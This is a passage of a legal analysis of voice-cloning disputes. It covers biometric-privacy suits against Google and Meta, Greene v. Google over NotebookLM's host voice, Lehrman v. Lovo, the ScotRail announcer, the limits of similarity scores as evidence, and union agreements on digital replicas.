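Google also argues that data is a voiceprint only if it can identify a person. It relies on *Zellmer v. Meta*, in which a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Meta's "face signatures", strings of numbers computed from photographs, fell outside BIPA because they could not identify anyone. Under that ruling, though, the law applies if a company could use the data to identify people, even if it never does.

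*Delgado v. Meta* applies this test to voices. Natalie Delgado, who used Facebook and Messenger, alleges that Meta made voiceprints from the speech she sent through them. In 2024 Judge Susan Illston let the voiceprint claims proceed. According to Kaamel, Illston relied on Meta's patents for identifying users by voice and on a privacy notice about recordings that could identify them. In a later order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the appeals court had decided *Zellmer* after discovery, when it had a detailed record of how the face signatures worked.

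Meta then asked Illston to rule in its favour without a trial, and she refused in May 2026. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she found a factual dispute over whether Meta could identify Delgado from her recordings. Dinzeo's *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (2026) adds that the dispute concerned Meta's voice-processing systems together with its account data. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* that companies could therefore face claims even if they never use voice data to identify anyone.

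Illston did not find that Meta had made voiceprints, or decide when a recording becomes one. The ruling does not bind judges in Illinois, but it weakens any defence that depends only on Google never having tried to identify the people in its training data.

Delgado had an account, which gave Meta a name to connect with her voice. The Marin plaintiffs had no such account for the recordings at issue, but many of those recordings were online with their names attached. If Google kept the names with the audio, its data would be more like Meta's. If it discarded them, as was done with Emilia's clips, identifying the speakers would require comparing their voices with other recordings.

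Google probably has the technology to make that comparison. But in Kogon it argues that having material that could be made into a voiceprint is different from collecting a voiceprint. Without that distinction, "capable of identifying" would cover almost every recording, because suitable software can compare any clear voice with a known sample. The useful test is therefore whether the data Google created could identify a speaker, rather than whether Google could do so from the original audio.

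Defendants have had mixed results with this argument before discovery. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's* (2022), a customer alleged that a drive-through voice assistant measured voices and used the results to recognise returning customers. The judge thought pitch or accent alone could not identify someone, but allowed the claim because the assistant had allegedly recognised customers. In 2023 YouTube argued that it had not used, and could not use, face data from uploaded videos to identify people. The judge refused to dismiss that case, according to Duane Morris.

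The plaintiffs also sue under the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, which protects a voice that an ordinary listener would recognise and, since January 2025, has also covered unauthorised digital replicas. According to Kaamel, Google responds that the plaintiffs don't allege that anyone would recognise them in its synthetic voices. In Kogon, Google also argues that the Act prohibits using someone's identity to help sell something, and that training a model does not do this. Without an example of a synthetic voice that sounds like one of the plaintiffs, this claim looks weaker than the one under BIPA.

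### YouTube's terms as a licence

Google told Judge Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026). In its Kogon brief, Google says that uploaders grant YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, a licence to use, copy and adapt their videos without payment. Google traces similar wording back to 2008 and argues that the licence covers training.

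The Marin plaintiffs say that YouTube added an explicit right to use videos for "machine learning and AI applications" only in September 2024, and they take this as a sign that Google lacked the right before then. The inference is uncertain, because companies also add explicit wording to remove doubt about rights they think they already have.

Their stronger reply is that an uploader can't license rights that belong to someone else. If a Chicago station uploads Marin's interview with a witness, it can license its copyright in the report, but neither Marin nor the witness has signed a release under BIPA. Some of the recordings could also have come from outside YouTube, whose terms would not cover a copy taken from Media Burn or an audiobook shop.

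Google concedes in a footnote to its Kogon brief that the musicians' BIPA claim falls outside the YouTube licence, because BIPA requires a separate and specific written release. Those musicians had themselves accepted YouTube's terms, so it would be hard to argue that the same terms count as a release from an interviewee who had not.

Google argues in the alternative that federal copyright law overrides the BIPA claim because the musicians are really complaining about the use of their recordings. In radio presenter David Greene's separate suit, a judge rejected such an argument for an alleged imitation of his voice but distinguished imitation from the copying of recordings, as Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains. The ruling therefore gives the Marin plaintiffs only limited help.

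In September 2026, a judge dismissed another voiceprint suit, this one against Meta, because the user had accepted terms allowing the company to use his data when he opened his account, Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports. The user, a California resident, had sued under an anti-hacking law, alleging that Meta collected his voiceprint when he used Messenger, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

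Marin differs from Delgado in the laws involved. General permission can defeat a claim that a company took data without authorisation, but BIPA requires notice of the specific collection and a signed release. Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, notes that a separate BIPA case against Meta continues. If two people sent similar voice messages through the same service, therefore, only the one protected by Illinois law might have a claim.

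### Whether Google could destroy or retrain its models

In addition to money, the plaintiffs ask the court to make Google name its training sources, destroy the voiceprints it collected, and either destroy the models that contain them or retrain those models without them. They argue that deleting files would not be enough, because the voiceprints are now part of the models' parameters.

Destroying a model is technically simple if only its developer has copies, and there is some precedent for it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reached a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models developed with its users' photographs. But Everalbum agreed to the order and knew which users' photographs it had. A judge would probably hesitate to shut down products used by millions of people over recordings that make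 up a small share of the training data.

Retraining would preserve the products but take more work:

1. Google would search its records for the plaintiffs' programmes and remove them.
2. It would look for the same voices in clips that other people had uploaded, which might have no names attached.
3. It would train a new model from the beginning on the remaining speech.
4. It would replace later models and products built on the old one, including any trained on speech that the old model had generated.

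This seems feasible for seven well-known people. Kim and colleagues did the same for ten speakers in their cloning experiment, although they had less speech and their recordings were already sorted by speaker. Google could reduce the cost by leaving the recordings out of its next model instead of rebuilding the current one, but the current model would stay in use until then.

The search would be much harder for the whole class. Google could not tell from the sound of an interview that it was recorded in Illinois, and a caller's name may not appear anywhere. Google might have to discard every recording whose origin it could not establish. How many that would be depends on how good its records are, which only discovery could reveal.

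Once a company has released an open-weight model, a court could stop the company from distributing it further but could not recall every copy. This matters more in some of the other suits. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Nvidia of distributing its models commercially. Meta kept the parameters of Voicebox private because of the risk of misuse, but published those of other speech models.

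Retraining would also do little about the harms the plaintiffs describe. They say Google's synthetic voices compete with narrators who charge $250 to $400 per finished hour. A model trained on other people's voices would still compete with those narrators, and would probably be about as good. Retraining wouldn't stop anyone from cloning Marin's voice from a short clip either.

An order to disclose the sources would be easier to carry out than an order to retrain, and might be more useful to broadcasters. Stations could check whether Google had taken programmes from their websites, and presenters could learn whether they had a claim. Disclosure would help a caller only if Google's records identified the programme and the caller remembered being on it.

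## Greene, Lovo and ScotRail: three disputes over a synthetic voice

Three disputes each began when someone heard a product and asked where its voice had come from. David Greene, a former host on the American public radio network NPR, says a voice in Google's NotebookLM imitates his. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, found their voices on sale from Lovo, a text-to-speech company. Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice-over artist, recognised her voice in the announcements on ScotRail trains. By contrast, the Chicago plaintiffs suing Google have not identified a synthetic voice that sounds like any of them.

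Google denies that its voice has anything to do with Greene. Lovo and ReadSpeaker, the company that made the ScotRail voice, had both paid the actors for recordings, and those two disputes are about what the actors had agreed to.

### Midler v. Ford: the older rule on imitation

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager turned the agency down. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Many people who heard the commercial thought it was Midler.

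A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue under California's judge-made common law. Under the court's narrow rule, a company is liable if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

Midler lost one argument that could matter to Greene. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code forbids the commercial use of a person's voice without consent. The court read this to mean the person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, so Midler could sue over the imitation only under the common law.

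Four years later the same court upheld more than $2 million in damages for the singer Tom Waits, after the snack company Frito-Lay used a soundalike in a radio commercial. Waits could prove intent fairly easily, because the advertising agency had auditioned singers and chosen one known for imitating him. The jury had to find that the commercial copied Waits's voice, not just his style of singing.

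### Greene v. Google: who heard the resemblance

Greene co-hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for eight years and now presents *Left, Right & Center*, a political podcast. In autumn 2024, friends and former colleagues began asking whether he had licensed his voice to Google. They had heard Audio Overviews, the NotebookLM feature in which two synthetic hosts discuss a user's documents, and thought the male host sounded like him.

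The best evidence of resemblance comes from people who named Greene without being asked about him. In October 2024, more than a year before he sued, an article from the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation, described the voice as eerily like his. *He spent decades perfecting his voice*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that Mike Pesca, a podcaster who used to work with Greene at NPR, recognised him immediately and assumed Google had paid him. It also says that other listeners thought the voice sounded like someone else, such as the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or Dax Shepard of *Armchair Expert*.

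Greene's complaint, which the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner filed in January 2026, cites a second review that helps him less. In it, a writer for a travel technology website compared the hosts to a "typical NPR explainer" and did not mention Greene. The comparison fits Google's position at least as well as his, since a voice can resemble a kind of presenter without imitating a particular one.

In NPR's *Former 'Morning Edition' host accuses Google of stealing his voice* (2026), Greene says that besides the sound of the voice, he recognises his own way of emphasising words and putting questions together, as well as the "ums" and "likes" he had tried to cut down on. These filler words are weaker evidence, because Google wanted its hosts to sound conversational and many people say "um" and "like".

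Google calls the allegations baseless and says the male voice is "based on a paid professional actor Google hired", but it has not publicly named the actor. Greene's lawyers argue that his voice could not have appeared in NotebookLM's podcasts unless it had first been in the training data. That is technically wrong, since cloning models can imitate people they never trained on, and a human can also imitate a voice, as Hedwig did. The complaint also includes a safer argument, that Google made the voice sound like Greene "regardless of the precise technical means used".

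### Greene's claims and the two rulings

Greene brings claims under section 3344 and the common-law right of publicity, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. If Google did use an actor, the section 3344 claim could fail for the same reason Midler's did. The common-law claim could still succeed if Google set out to imitate Greene.

Greene wants damages for every podcast made with the voice, deletion of data related to him, and an end to products that rely on it. Section 3344 sets minimum damages of $750. If a court counted each podcast separately, the minimum would be $750 million for every million podcasts, though it might well treat the whole product as a single use.

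Google moved the suit to federal court in March 2026, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his programmes and that federal copyright law overrode his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer sent the case back to state court in July. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that the claims concern what NotebookLM produces, and that copying would only have been a means of producing it.

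Breyer's reasoning depends on the difference between a voice and a vocal performance. Copyright law covers a taped performance because it is fixed, but a voice can't be fixed because no recording can contain everything a person might say with it. Google relied on *Laws v. Sony*, in which a singer complained about a sample taken from her own recording and lost because copyright law governed that use. Greene, however, is complaining about sentences he never spoke. Google also tried to distinguish *Midler* because a human had done the imitating in that case, but Breyer found that nothing in the decision depended on this.

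The order helps presenters who do not own their programmes. If copyright were the only route, perhaps only a station could sue. But the order limits what Greene can argue. Breyer noted that federal law would displace, or pre-empt, an unfair competition claim based on the copying itself. Greene therefore has good reason to concentrate on how the voice sounds, even though he also alleges that Google trained on his programmes.

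Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, a request to reject claims as legally insufficient even if everything in the complaint is true. In *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, Coats (2026) reported on 29 October that a California judge had overruled the demurrer. The case can now go forward, and Greene can demand documents and testimony about how Google made the voice.

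The ruling left open whether the voice sounds like Greene, whether Google trained on his programmes and whether the actor exists. Google's statement about an actor could not defeat the complaint at this stage, but Google can raise that evidence later, in a request for judgment without a trial or before a jury. A trial judge's decision on a demurrer does not bind other courts, though other presenters may find it encouraging.

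James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told The Washington Post that Greene must show that enough people take the Google host's voice for his to affect his reputation or opportunities, but need not prove that Google trained on his voice or that the two voices are identical. *Morning Edition* had about 13 million listeners, which gives him a much better chance of showing this than most presenters have. Google never said its host was Greene, but that may not be a complete defence. As Harrison points out about new programmes made from old talk shows, a disclaimer can reduce confusion without removing a claim over the use of someone's identity.

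### Lehrman v. Lovo: recordings made for "research"

Lehrman and Sage knew where their synthetic voices came from. Lovo had hired both through Fiverr, a freelancing website, using accounts that did not show the company's name. Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, sets out these allegations, which he had to accept as true when Lovo asked him to dismiss the case.

A Lovo employee approached Lehrman in May 2020 and said the recordings were for internal, academic research. Before delivering anything, Lehrman asked for and received a written guarantee that they would serve no other purpose. Lovo paid him $1,200. Sage had been told in October 2019 that she was reading test scripts for radio advertisements, which would stay inside the company and so "not require rights of any sort". She received $400.

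Lehrman and Sage found out when they listened to a podcast, *Deadline Strike Talk*, whose synthetic narrator sounded like Lehrman. Lovo was selling this voice as Kyle Snow and a clone of Sage's as Sally Coleman. According to the actors, Kyle Snow was the software's default voice for a time. Lovo had also played Sage's original recording next to its clone in a pitch to investors and posted the presentation on YouTube.

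When the actors' lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo confirmed that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It said that it had full permission, that sales were negligible and that it had taken the voices down. The actors say the voices remained available. But Lovo's admission settled whose recordings it had used, which is the main question in Greene's case.

Judge Oetken ruled in July 2025. The table shows what he let the actors pursue.

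| Claim | What it concerned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Use beyond the limits in the Fiverr messages | Survived |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Commercial use of a person's voice without written consent | Survived |
| New York consumer protection law | Misleading conduct towards customers | Survived |
| Copyright, original recordings | Lovo playing Sage's recording in public | Survived |
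| Copyright, training | Use of the recordings to train Lovo's software | Failed as pleaded |
| Copyright, clones | New speech that imitates the recorded voices | Failed |
| Federal trademark law | False association and false advertising | Failed |
| Fraud, conversion, unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Other wrongs under state common law | Failed |

Lovo argued that there was no valid contract, partly because New York law requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be completed within a year. Oetken thought the messages could be enough, because they described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and a username can count as a signature. If Lehrman had not asked questions before delivery, he would have had only Fiverr's general terms, which Lovo relied on as the source of its rights.

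The Civil Rights Law protects the actors' identity even where a contract doesn't address it. New York had recently added protection for digital replicas of dead performers, and Lovo argued that this excluded living people. Oetken disagreed because the older sections already covered them. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) describes the test as whether a clone is a recognisable representation of the person. This is easier to meet than the *Midler* rule, which requires a voice that is distinctive and widely known. Colleagues and clients may immediately recognise a working voice actor whose name the public has never heard.

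*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025), an American legal scholar's account of the ruling, describes the right of publicity as the main surviving basis for the case. Oetken accepted that a voice could sometimes work like a trademark, even if its owner was not a celebrity. But a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were the product.

### Why copyright covers the recording and not the voice

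Copyright in a sound recording protects the particular sounds on it. US law expressly excludes from that protection any new recording of other sounds, even if they imitate the original. Lovo could therefore infringe Sage's copyright by playing ten seconds of her tape to investors, but not by generating ten seconds of new speech that sounds exactly like her. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, draws the same distinction between recordings and the attributes of a voice.

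The rule makes sense because if the first person to record a husky alto owned the sound, later singers with similar voices would need permission to work. Copyright also lasts for decades after a performer's death, and it can be sold, so a record company might end up owning a voice that its singer still uses.

Training is a separate issue because developers normally copy recordings to train on them. Oetken rejected the actors' claim about training because they had not explained well enough how it infringed their rights, which leaves room for a better-argued claim. Such a claim would belong to whoever owns the recording. Lehrman and Sage had registered their own recordings, but a staff presenter usually could not do so.

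### ScotRail: what Potter's contract allowed

ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, introduced a synthetic announcer called Iona on some of its trains. In May 2025 Potter said publicly that the voice was hers. She had made recordings for ReadSpeaker in 2021 and said she had understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. Nobody had asked her about train announcements, and she wanted ScotRail to remove the voice.

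ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with Potter and had already addressed her concerns through her lawyer. ScotRail considered the dispute a matter for Potter and ReadSpeaker to settle, and at first kept Iona in service. Later in 2025, after a public campaign, it said it would replace the voice. No court ruled on the dispute.

The outcome therefore does not show who was right about the contract, which neither side has published. An ordinary voice-over contract covers a script and often a period of use, after which the client has to pay again. A contract for a synthetic voice may let the company generate any sentence for any customer. If Potter's contract allowed this and did not exclude public announcements, ReadSpeaker could have been within its rights even if she had never imagined her voice being used on trains. But if the contract limited use to accessibility and e-learning, ScotRail's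 announcements would be hard to defend.

Lehrman and Sage gained much from New York's law, and Potter has no British equivalent to rely on. A passing-off claim would probably not help her, because few passengers would know her name or think she was endorsing ScotRail. Data protection law might help, but a company can sometimes rely on a contract as its lawful basis, and then withdrawing consent would not automatically end the use.

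ScotRail was easier to persuade than an AI company might have been, because it is a public body with one announcement system and could replace the voice without rebuilding a product. Its decision did not by itself stop ReadSpeaker's other customers from using recordings or voices they had already licensed.

### What a similarity score measures

Greene hired a company that searches the internet for voice deepfakes to compare him with NotebookLM's male host. Its software computed a speaker embedding for each voice and then the cosine similarity between them. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this is

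cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A higher score normally means the voices are more similar.

Four speaker recognition models gave Greene and the synthetic male host similarity scores of about 0.53 to 0.61. No other NPR host in the comparison scored above about 0.35 against the synthetic voice. Greene and another *Morning Edition* host, A Martínez, scored 0.34 and 0.24 against each other in two tests. The synthetic voice was closer to Greene's than Martínez's was, which supports listeners' reports of a resemblance.

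The company described the scores as 53–60% confidence that Google had trained on Greene's voice, and its chief executive was confident that Google had done so. Neither conclusion follows from the scores, because a cosine similarity of 0.6 is not a 60% probability and the calculation uses no information about training. It would give the same result whether the voice came from Greene's programmes or from an actor who sounded like him.

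Kim and colleagues left ten speakers out of VoiceBox's training data, but its clones of those speakers also scored about as high as real recordings of one person. A high score therefore does not show that someone's recordings were in the training data.

An expert needs to know how often a score occurs by chance before treating it as evidence of identity. The usual forensic measure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of such a score if the voice came from Greene divided by the probability if it came from someone else. The second probability should come from people who could plausibly be mistaken for him, such as American men of a similar age who present podcasts. A handful of NPR hosts is too small a group, and it leaves out Laporte and Shepard, whom some listeners had named.

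The significance of a high similarity score also depends on how many presenters there are. Suppose that only one male presenter in 500 would match the NotebookLM voice as closely as Greene by coincidence. If 5,000 men present American podcasts and radio programmes, about ten of them would score that high, and each could commission a report like Greene's. Greene was tested because people had already noticed the likeness, so his high score is less surprising than one from a presenter picked at random.

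Developers mostly test speaker recognition software on recordings of real people, and a threshold that works for comparing two telephone calls may not work for comparing a studio recording with a synthesiser's output. An expert would have to test the software on synthetic voices with known origins, including voices built from recordings of actors who sound like somebody else.

### Telling a copy from a soundalike or a blend

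A court could get much better evidence from Google's records. The table lists four possible origins of the voice.

| Origin of the voice | Records that could show it | Likely result under *Midler*, if listeners recognise Greene |
|---|---|---|
| Built from Greene's recordings | Fine-tuning files or reference clips of Greene | Strong claim, especially if Google knew whose voice it was |
| An actor asked to sound like Greene | Casting brief, audition notes, messages to the actor | Strong claim, as with Hedwig |
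| An actor who happens to sound like Greene | Session recordings, and a brief with no reference to Greene | Weak claim without evidence of deliberate imitation |
| A blend of several speakers | List of speakers and their weights, notes on why staff chose the result | Depends on whether staff chose it for its likeness to Greene |

All four could produce a similar score against Greene. The obvious next test is to compare the NotebookLM host's voice with the actor's. If Google's account is right, recordings of the actor's normal speech should be much closer to the synthetic host than Greene's are. If Greene's were closer, Google would have to explain why. The actor could have put on a different voice in the studio, for example, so the session recordings and the director's instructions would also matter.

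Google's account and Greene's allegation about training could also both be true. Google may have pretrained the model on a large collection of speech and then fine-tuned it on voice actors, as its researchers did with their dialogue model. In that case, the pretraining data could have included years of *Morning Edition*, while the synthetic host's voice came from an actor. Finding Greene's programmes in that data would support his allegation of copying but would not explain the resemblance.

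A blend is harder to judge because there may be no single person to compare it with. A developer can average the speaker embeddings of several people, or choose a point between them, and get a voice that belongs to none of them. Some blends will closely resemble a real person's voice by accident. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told The Washington Post that Greene may lose if a jury hears only an "archetypal anchorperson's tone and delivery" learned from a large dataset. But calling a voice a blend should not end the inquiry, because someone who generates hundreds of blends and picks the one that sounds most like a famous presenter has imitated that presenter as deliberately as Ford's agency imitated Midler.

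Listeners would still have to decide how recognisable the result is. A fair test would play short clips of the NotebookLM voice, other presenters and unfamiliar actors to people who know Greene's work, and ask whether they recognised anyone. Asking whether a clip "sounds like David Greene" would suggest the answer. The speakers should read the same words, because NotebookLM's banter could remind people of public radio whoever was speaking. Using the same words would also separate Greene's voice from the phrasing he recognised. Speaker embeddings largely ignore that phrasing, and after the Waits case it may count only as style.

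Intent is probably the weakest part of Greene's case so far. Ford's agency tried to hire Midler before it hired her imitator, which made its purpose obvious. Greene says Google never contacted him, which shows he did not consent but leaves him without a rejected offer as evidence of intent. Internal messages could provide that evidence if Google's staff discussed him when they chose the voice.

They may also have discussed him afterwards. The Poynter article appeared within weeks of Audio Overviews' launch, and Google kept the voice. *Midler* concerned an imitation planned from the start, so it leaves open whether a company becomes liable if it keeps an accidental soundalike after learning whose voice listeners think they hear.

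## Equity and SAG-AFTRA: consent written into union agreements

Gayanne Potter, the voice-over artist in the ScotRail dispute, could rely only on her own contract with ReadSpeaker. Unions try to prevent such disputes by agreeing terms in advance for everyone who does a certain kind of work. Equity represents actors and other performers in Britain. SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, represents actors, announcers and many broadcasters in the United States. Both have won rules on digital replicas but have had much less success limiting AI training.

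### How a union's terms reach an individual contract

A union negotiates minimum terms with an employer or a trade body, and its members usually vote on them. Producers then include the terms in each performer's contract and can't offer even a newcomer less, though a star's agent can ask for more. Paul Lehrman got a written limit on Lovo's use of his recordings because he asked for one before delivering them. A collective agreement gives similar protection to people who don't think to ask, or who fear losing the job if they do.

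UK law presumes that a collective agreement is not a binding contract between the union and the employers unless they state in writing that it is. A performer can still sue over any of its terms that appear in their own contract. In the United States, SAG-AFTRA can enforce its collective agreements directly, usually by taking a dispute to a private arbitrator whose decision is binding.

### What Equity and Pact agreed

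In November 2026, Equity recommended that almost 8,000 members accept a three-year deal with Pact, which represents most of Britain's film and television production companies (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*). Under the deal, a producer gets permission to use a digital replica in one project instead of "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026).

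Producers would also have to pay performers for using their replicas and give access to the replicas only to people with a legitimate business need. They could not use a replica during a strike if that use requires consent. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports these terms, citing The Guardian, and says the deal would run from January 2027 to December 2029. The ballot closed on 30 November, but Equity does not appear to have announced the result by early December.

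The limit on access suits a body scan better than a voice. A studio can lock away the files from a scan, but a cloning model needs only a few seconds of clean dialogue, and every sound editor, dubbing studio and broadcaster that handles the programme has that much. Unless the limit also covers ordinary soundtracks, it protects a finished voice model but not the recordings someone could use to make another.

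### Why training was left out

Equity had wanted the deal to cover training too. Televisual published an open letter to Pact in which actors called training "a red line" and rejected any deal that did not protect their personal data from being used for it. In December 2025 Equity asked members whether they would refuse on-set scanning as a way to secure AI protections. According to IBC, turnout was 75.1% among 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers, and EconoTimes reports that 99.6% of those who voted said yes. The vote was not binding, and Equity would have needed a second, statutory ballot before any industrial action.

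Pact improved its AI offer in January 2026, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). But Equity told members in November that the final offer did not explicitly protect performances from being used for training. Paul W Fleming, the union's general secretary, called the offer's AI provisions the best in the business. That may be true of the rules on replicas, but the union had given up explicit protection against training, which had been its red line.

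The threat to refuse scans also gave actors less leverage over the use of their voices. A film actor can refuse a scan and still play the part, but a radio actor has to be recorded to do the job. That ordinary recording is already suitable training material, so there is no separate step at which the actor can refuse.

Pact has said more in public about scanning than about training. It replied to the ballot that most productions do not scan their casts, according to Particle.news' *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*. But producers have several likely reasons for resisting a limit on training:

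- **Control.** A production company licenses its programmes to broadcasters, streaming services and distributors. It would have to put the same limit into every sale, and it still couldn't stop strangers from scraping the programme.
- **Money.** Developers pay for archives. If every actor had a veto, one refusal could keep a whole drama out of a sale.
- **Unsettled law.** The government told the UK Parliament that it no longer has a preferred option on AI and copyright. A producer who promises to ask for consent now may give up something that the law later allows without it.
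- **Everyday tools.** Software that cleans up dialogue or matches a dubbed voice may learn from a production's own recordings, and a broad ban could cover that too.

Equity could answer the objection about control by asking producers to take responsibility only for their own actions, such as selling recordings to a developer. The dispute over money is harder to resolve, because a right to refuse is valuable to actors only if it can stop the producer from making a sale.

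### Welsh television and the BBC

The agreement for programmes made for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster, is smaller but has broader wording. It runs until the end of 2027 and, according to the Morning Star, bars producers from digitally recreating, reusing or exploiting performers' voices, likenesses and performances without prior informed consent. An actor could argue that selling a performance as training data exploits it. On that reading, the S4C agreement would cover such sales, unlike the Pact offer.

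Equity bargains with the BBC separately. A drama that an independent company makes for BBC One can come under the Pact terms, but an episode of the BBC radio serial *The Archers* comes under the BBC's own arrangements with Equity. The Pact offer doesn't amend those arrangements, so a radio actor would need an equivalent clause in them to get the same protection. That clause would also need to cover audio recording, because a rule about scanning on set wouldn't protect someone who works only at a microphone.

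### SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract

SAG-AFTRA won its first detailed rules on digital replicas in film and television through the 2023 strike. The rules cover voices as well as faces. An employer owns a replica it makes while employing a performer, but can't use it in another project without new consent and, in most cases, further payment. SAG-AFTRA compares this to the reuse of film clips, where the producer owns the film but still needs the actor's permission and has to pay them to reuse a clip.

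Consent to a replica must be clear and conspicuous, and the producer must give details of the intended use. But SAG-AFTRA acknowledges in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* that a producer can refuse to hire a performer who says no. In Britain, consent given under that pressure might not count as "freely given" under data protection law, and a producer would be safer relying on another lawful basis.

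Payment for a replica depends on how many days the performer would have worked in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If a scene would have taken an actor three days, the producer owes three days' pay, even if the software finishes in an hour. This removes part of the incentive to use a replica, though the producer still saves on travel, studio time and scheduling.

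Under the 2023 rules, a performer's consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer never consented, the producer must ask the estate's representative, or the union if the producer can't find one. Living performers have no general right to withdraw consent to a use they have already accepted. Their main protection is that the producer must ask again for the next project.

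According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the contract requires no consent for routine edits, including noise reduction, changes of pitch and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". The last of these seems to allow a producer to fix a mispronounced name with a synthetic voice. It is less clear how many words a producer could add before an adjustment became a new performance.

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new four-year contract in June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiggin, the contract now explicitly covers replicas made without a scan, requires consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, and obliges producers to protect replicas from unauthorised copying. Of these, the dubbing rule matters most for voices, because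 it covers speech in a language the actor may not understand and so can't easily check.

The contract also restricts "synthetic performers", generated characters that are not tied to a consenting actor. A producer may use one only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a replica. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages higher than a live performer's pay, according to Particle.news. But RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out that the union has no right to strike over AI until 2030. That is a long time, given that voice cloning went from a research result to a common product in a few years.

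Neither Equity nor SAG-AFTRA has won performers a general right to refuse AI training on their performances. SAG-AFTRA said of its 2023 contract that it could return to the subject if courts and the US Copyright Office found that training requires consent.

### Radio adverts, audiobooks, games and news

SAG-AFTRA's film contract doesn't cover most audio work. The 2025 commercials contracts, which cover radio adverts, require a producer that plans to create or use a replica to give the performer 48 hours' notice before work starts. The notice can be shorter for someone hired at the last minute, according to DLA Piper (2025). This gives performers time to call an agent or the union before they reach the studio.

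Video game actors struck for 11 months, mainly over AI, before approving a contract in July 2025, as AP News' *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025) reports. The contract lets performers suspend their consent to new synthetic dialogue during a strike. SAG-AFTRA said that employers had offered protection during the talks only where a replica had a "one-to-one relationship" with a performer, and objected that a company could avoid every rule by blending two voices.

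In 2023, many audiobook narrators discovered that Findaway Voices, a distributor owned by Spotify, had a contract clause that let Apple use audiobook files for machine learning. Some had recorded books for authors who accepted the terms without asking them. After narrators and SAG-AFTRA complained, the companies agreed to stop using union members' files for machine learning. The union had no collective agreement with Apple on training, so it achieved this through pressure.

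News presenters have no single national contract. SAG-AFTRA bargains with broadcasters and stations individually, including NPR in public radio, so two presenters with the same job in different cities can have different AI terms. These terms matter more for a presenter than for most actors, because a station could use a replica every day, for example to read overnight bulletins, and might want to keep using it after the presenter leaves. Project-by-project consent doesn't suit a daily programme well, so a useful clause would have to name the kinds of item the replica may read, set a payment for each period of use and end the permission when the job ends.

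### Agreements with voice companies

SAG-AFTRA also signed agreements in 2024 with three companies that build synthetic voices: Replica Studios for video games, Narrativ for audio adverts and Ethovox for a general voice model. The table compares these agreements with the two film and television deals.

| Agreement | What the performer agrees to | Pay | How the performer can limit later use |
|---|---|---|---|
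| Equity and Pact (offer) | A replica in one project | Payment when the producer uses it | Refuse the next project |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television | A described use of a replica | Based on days of work in person | Refuse the next project |
| Replica Studios | A licensed voice for games | Agreed minimum terms | Opt out of new works |
| Narrativ | One advert at a time | The performer's own price, at or above the union minimum | Refuse the next advert |
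| Ethovox | Training a general model | A session fee and a share of revenue | Difficult after training, short of building a new model |

The Ethovox agreement is the only one of the five in which performers are specifically asked about training a general model. Performers receive a share of revenue for as long as the model uses their voices, so the company keeps paying for recordings it can't easily remove. Narrativ's terms give performers the most control over what a clone says, since they can turn down a political advert or a product they dislike.

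Some prominent voice actors attacked the Replica Studios deal when SAG-AFTRA announced it, saying that nobody had consulted them. A performer who refuses to license their voice may lose work to colleagues who accept, and individual consent does not prevent this. But the agreements show that a developer can get permission from professional speakers, at least for the relatively small sets of recordings it commissions itself.

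### The dispute over child voice actors

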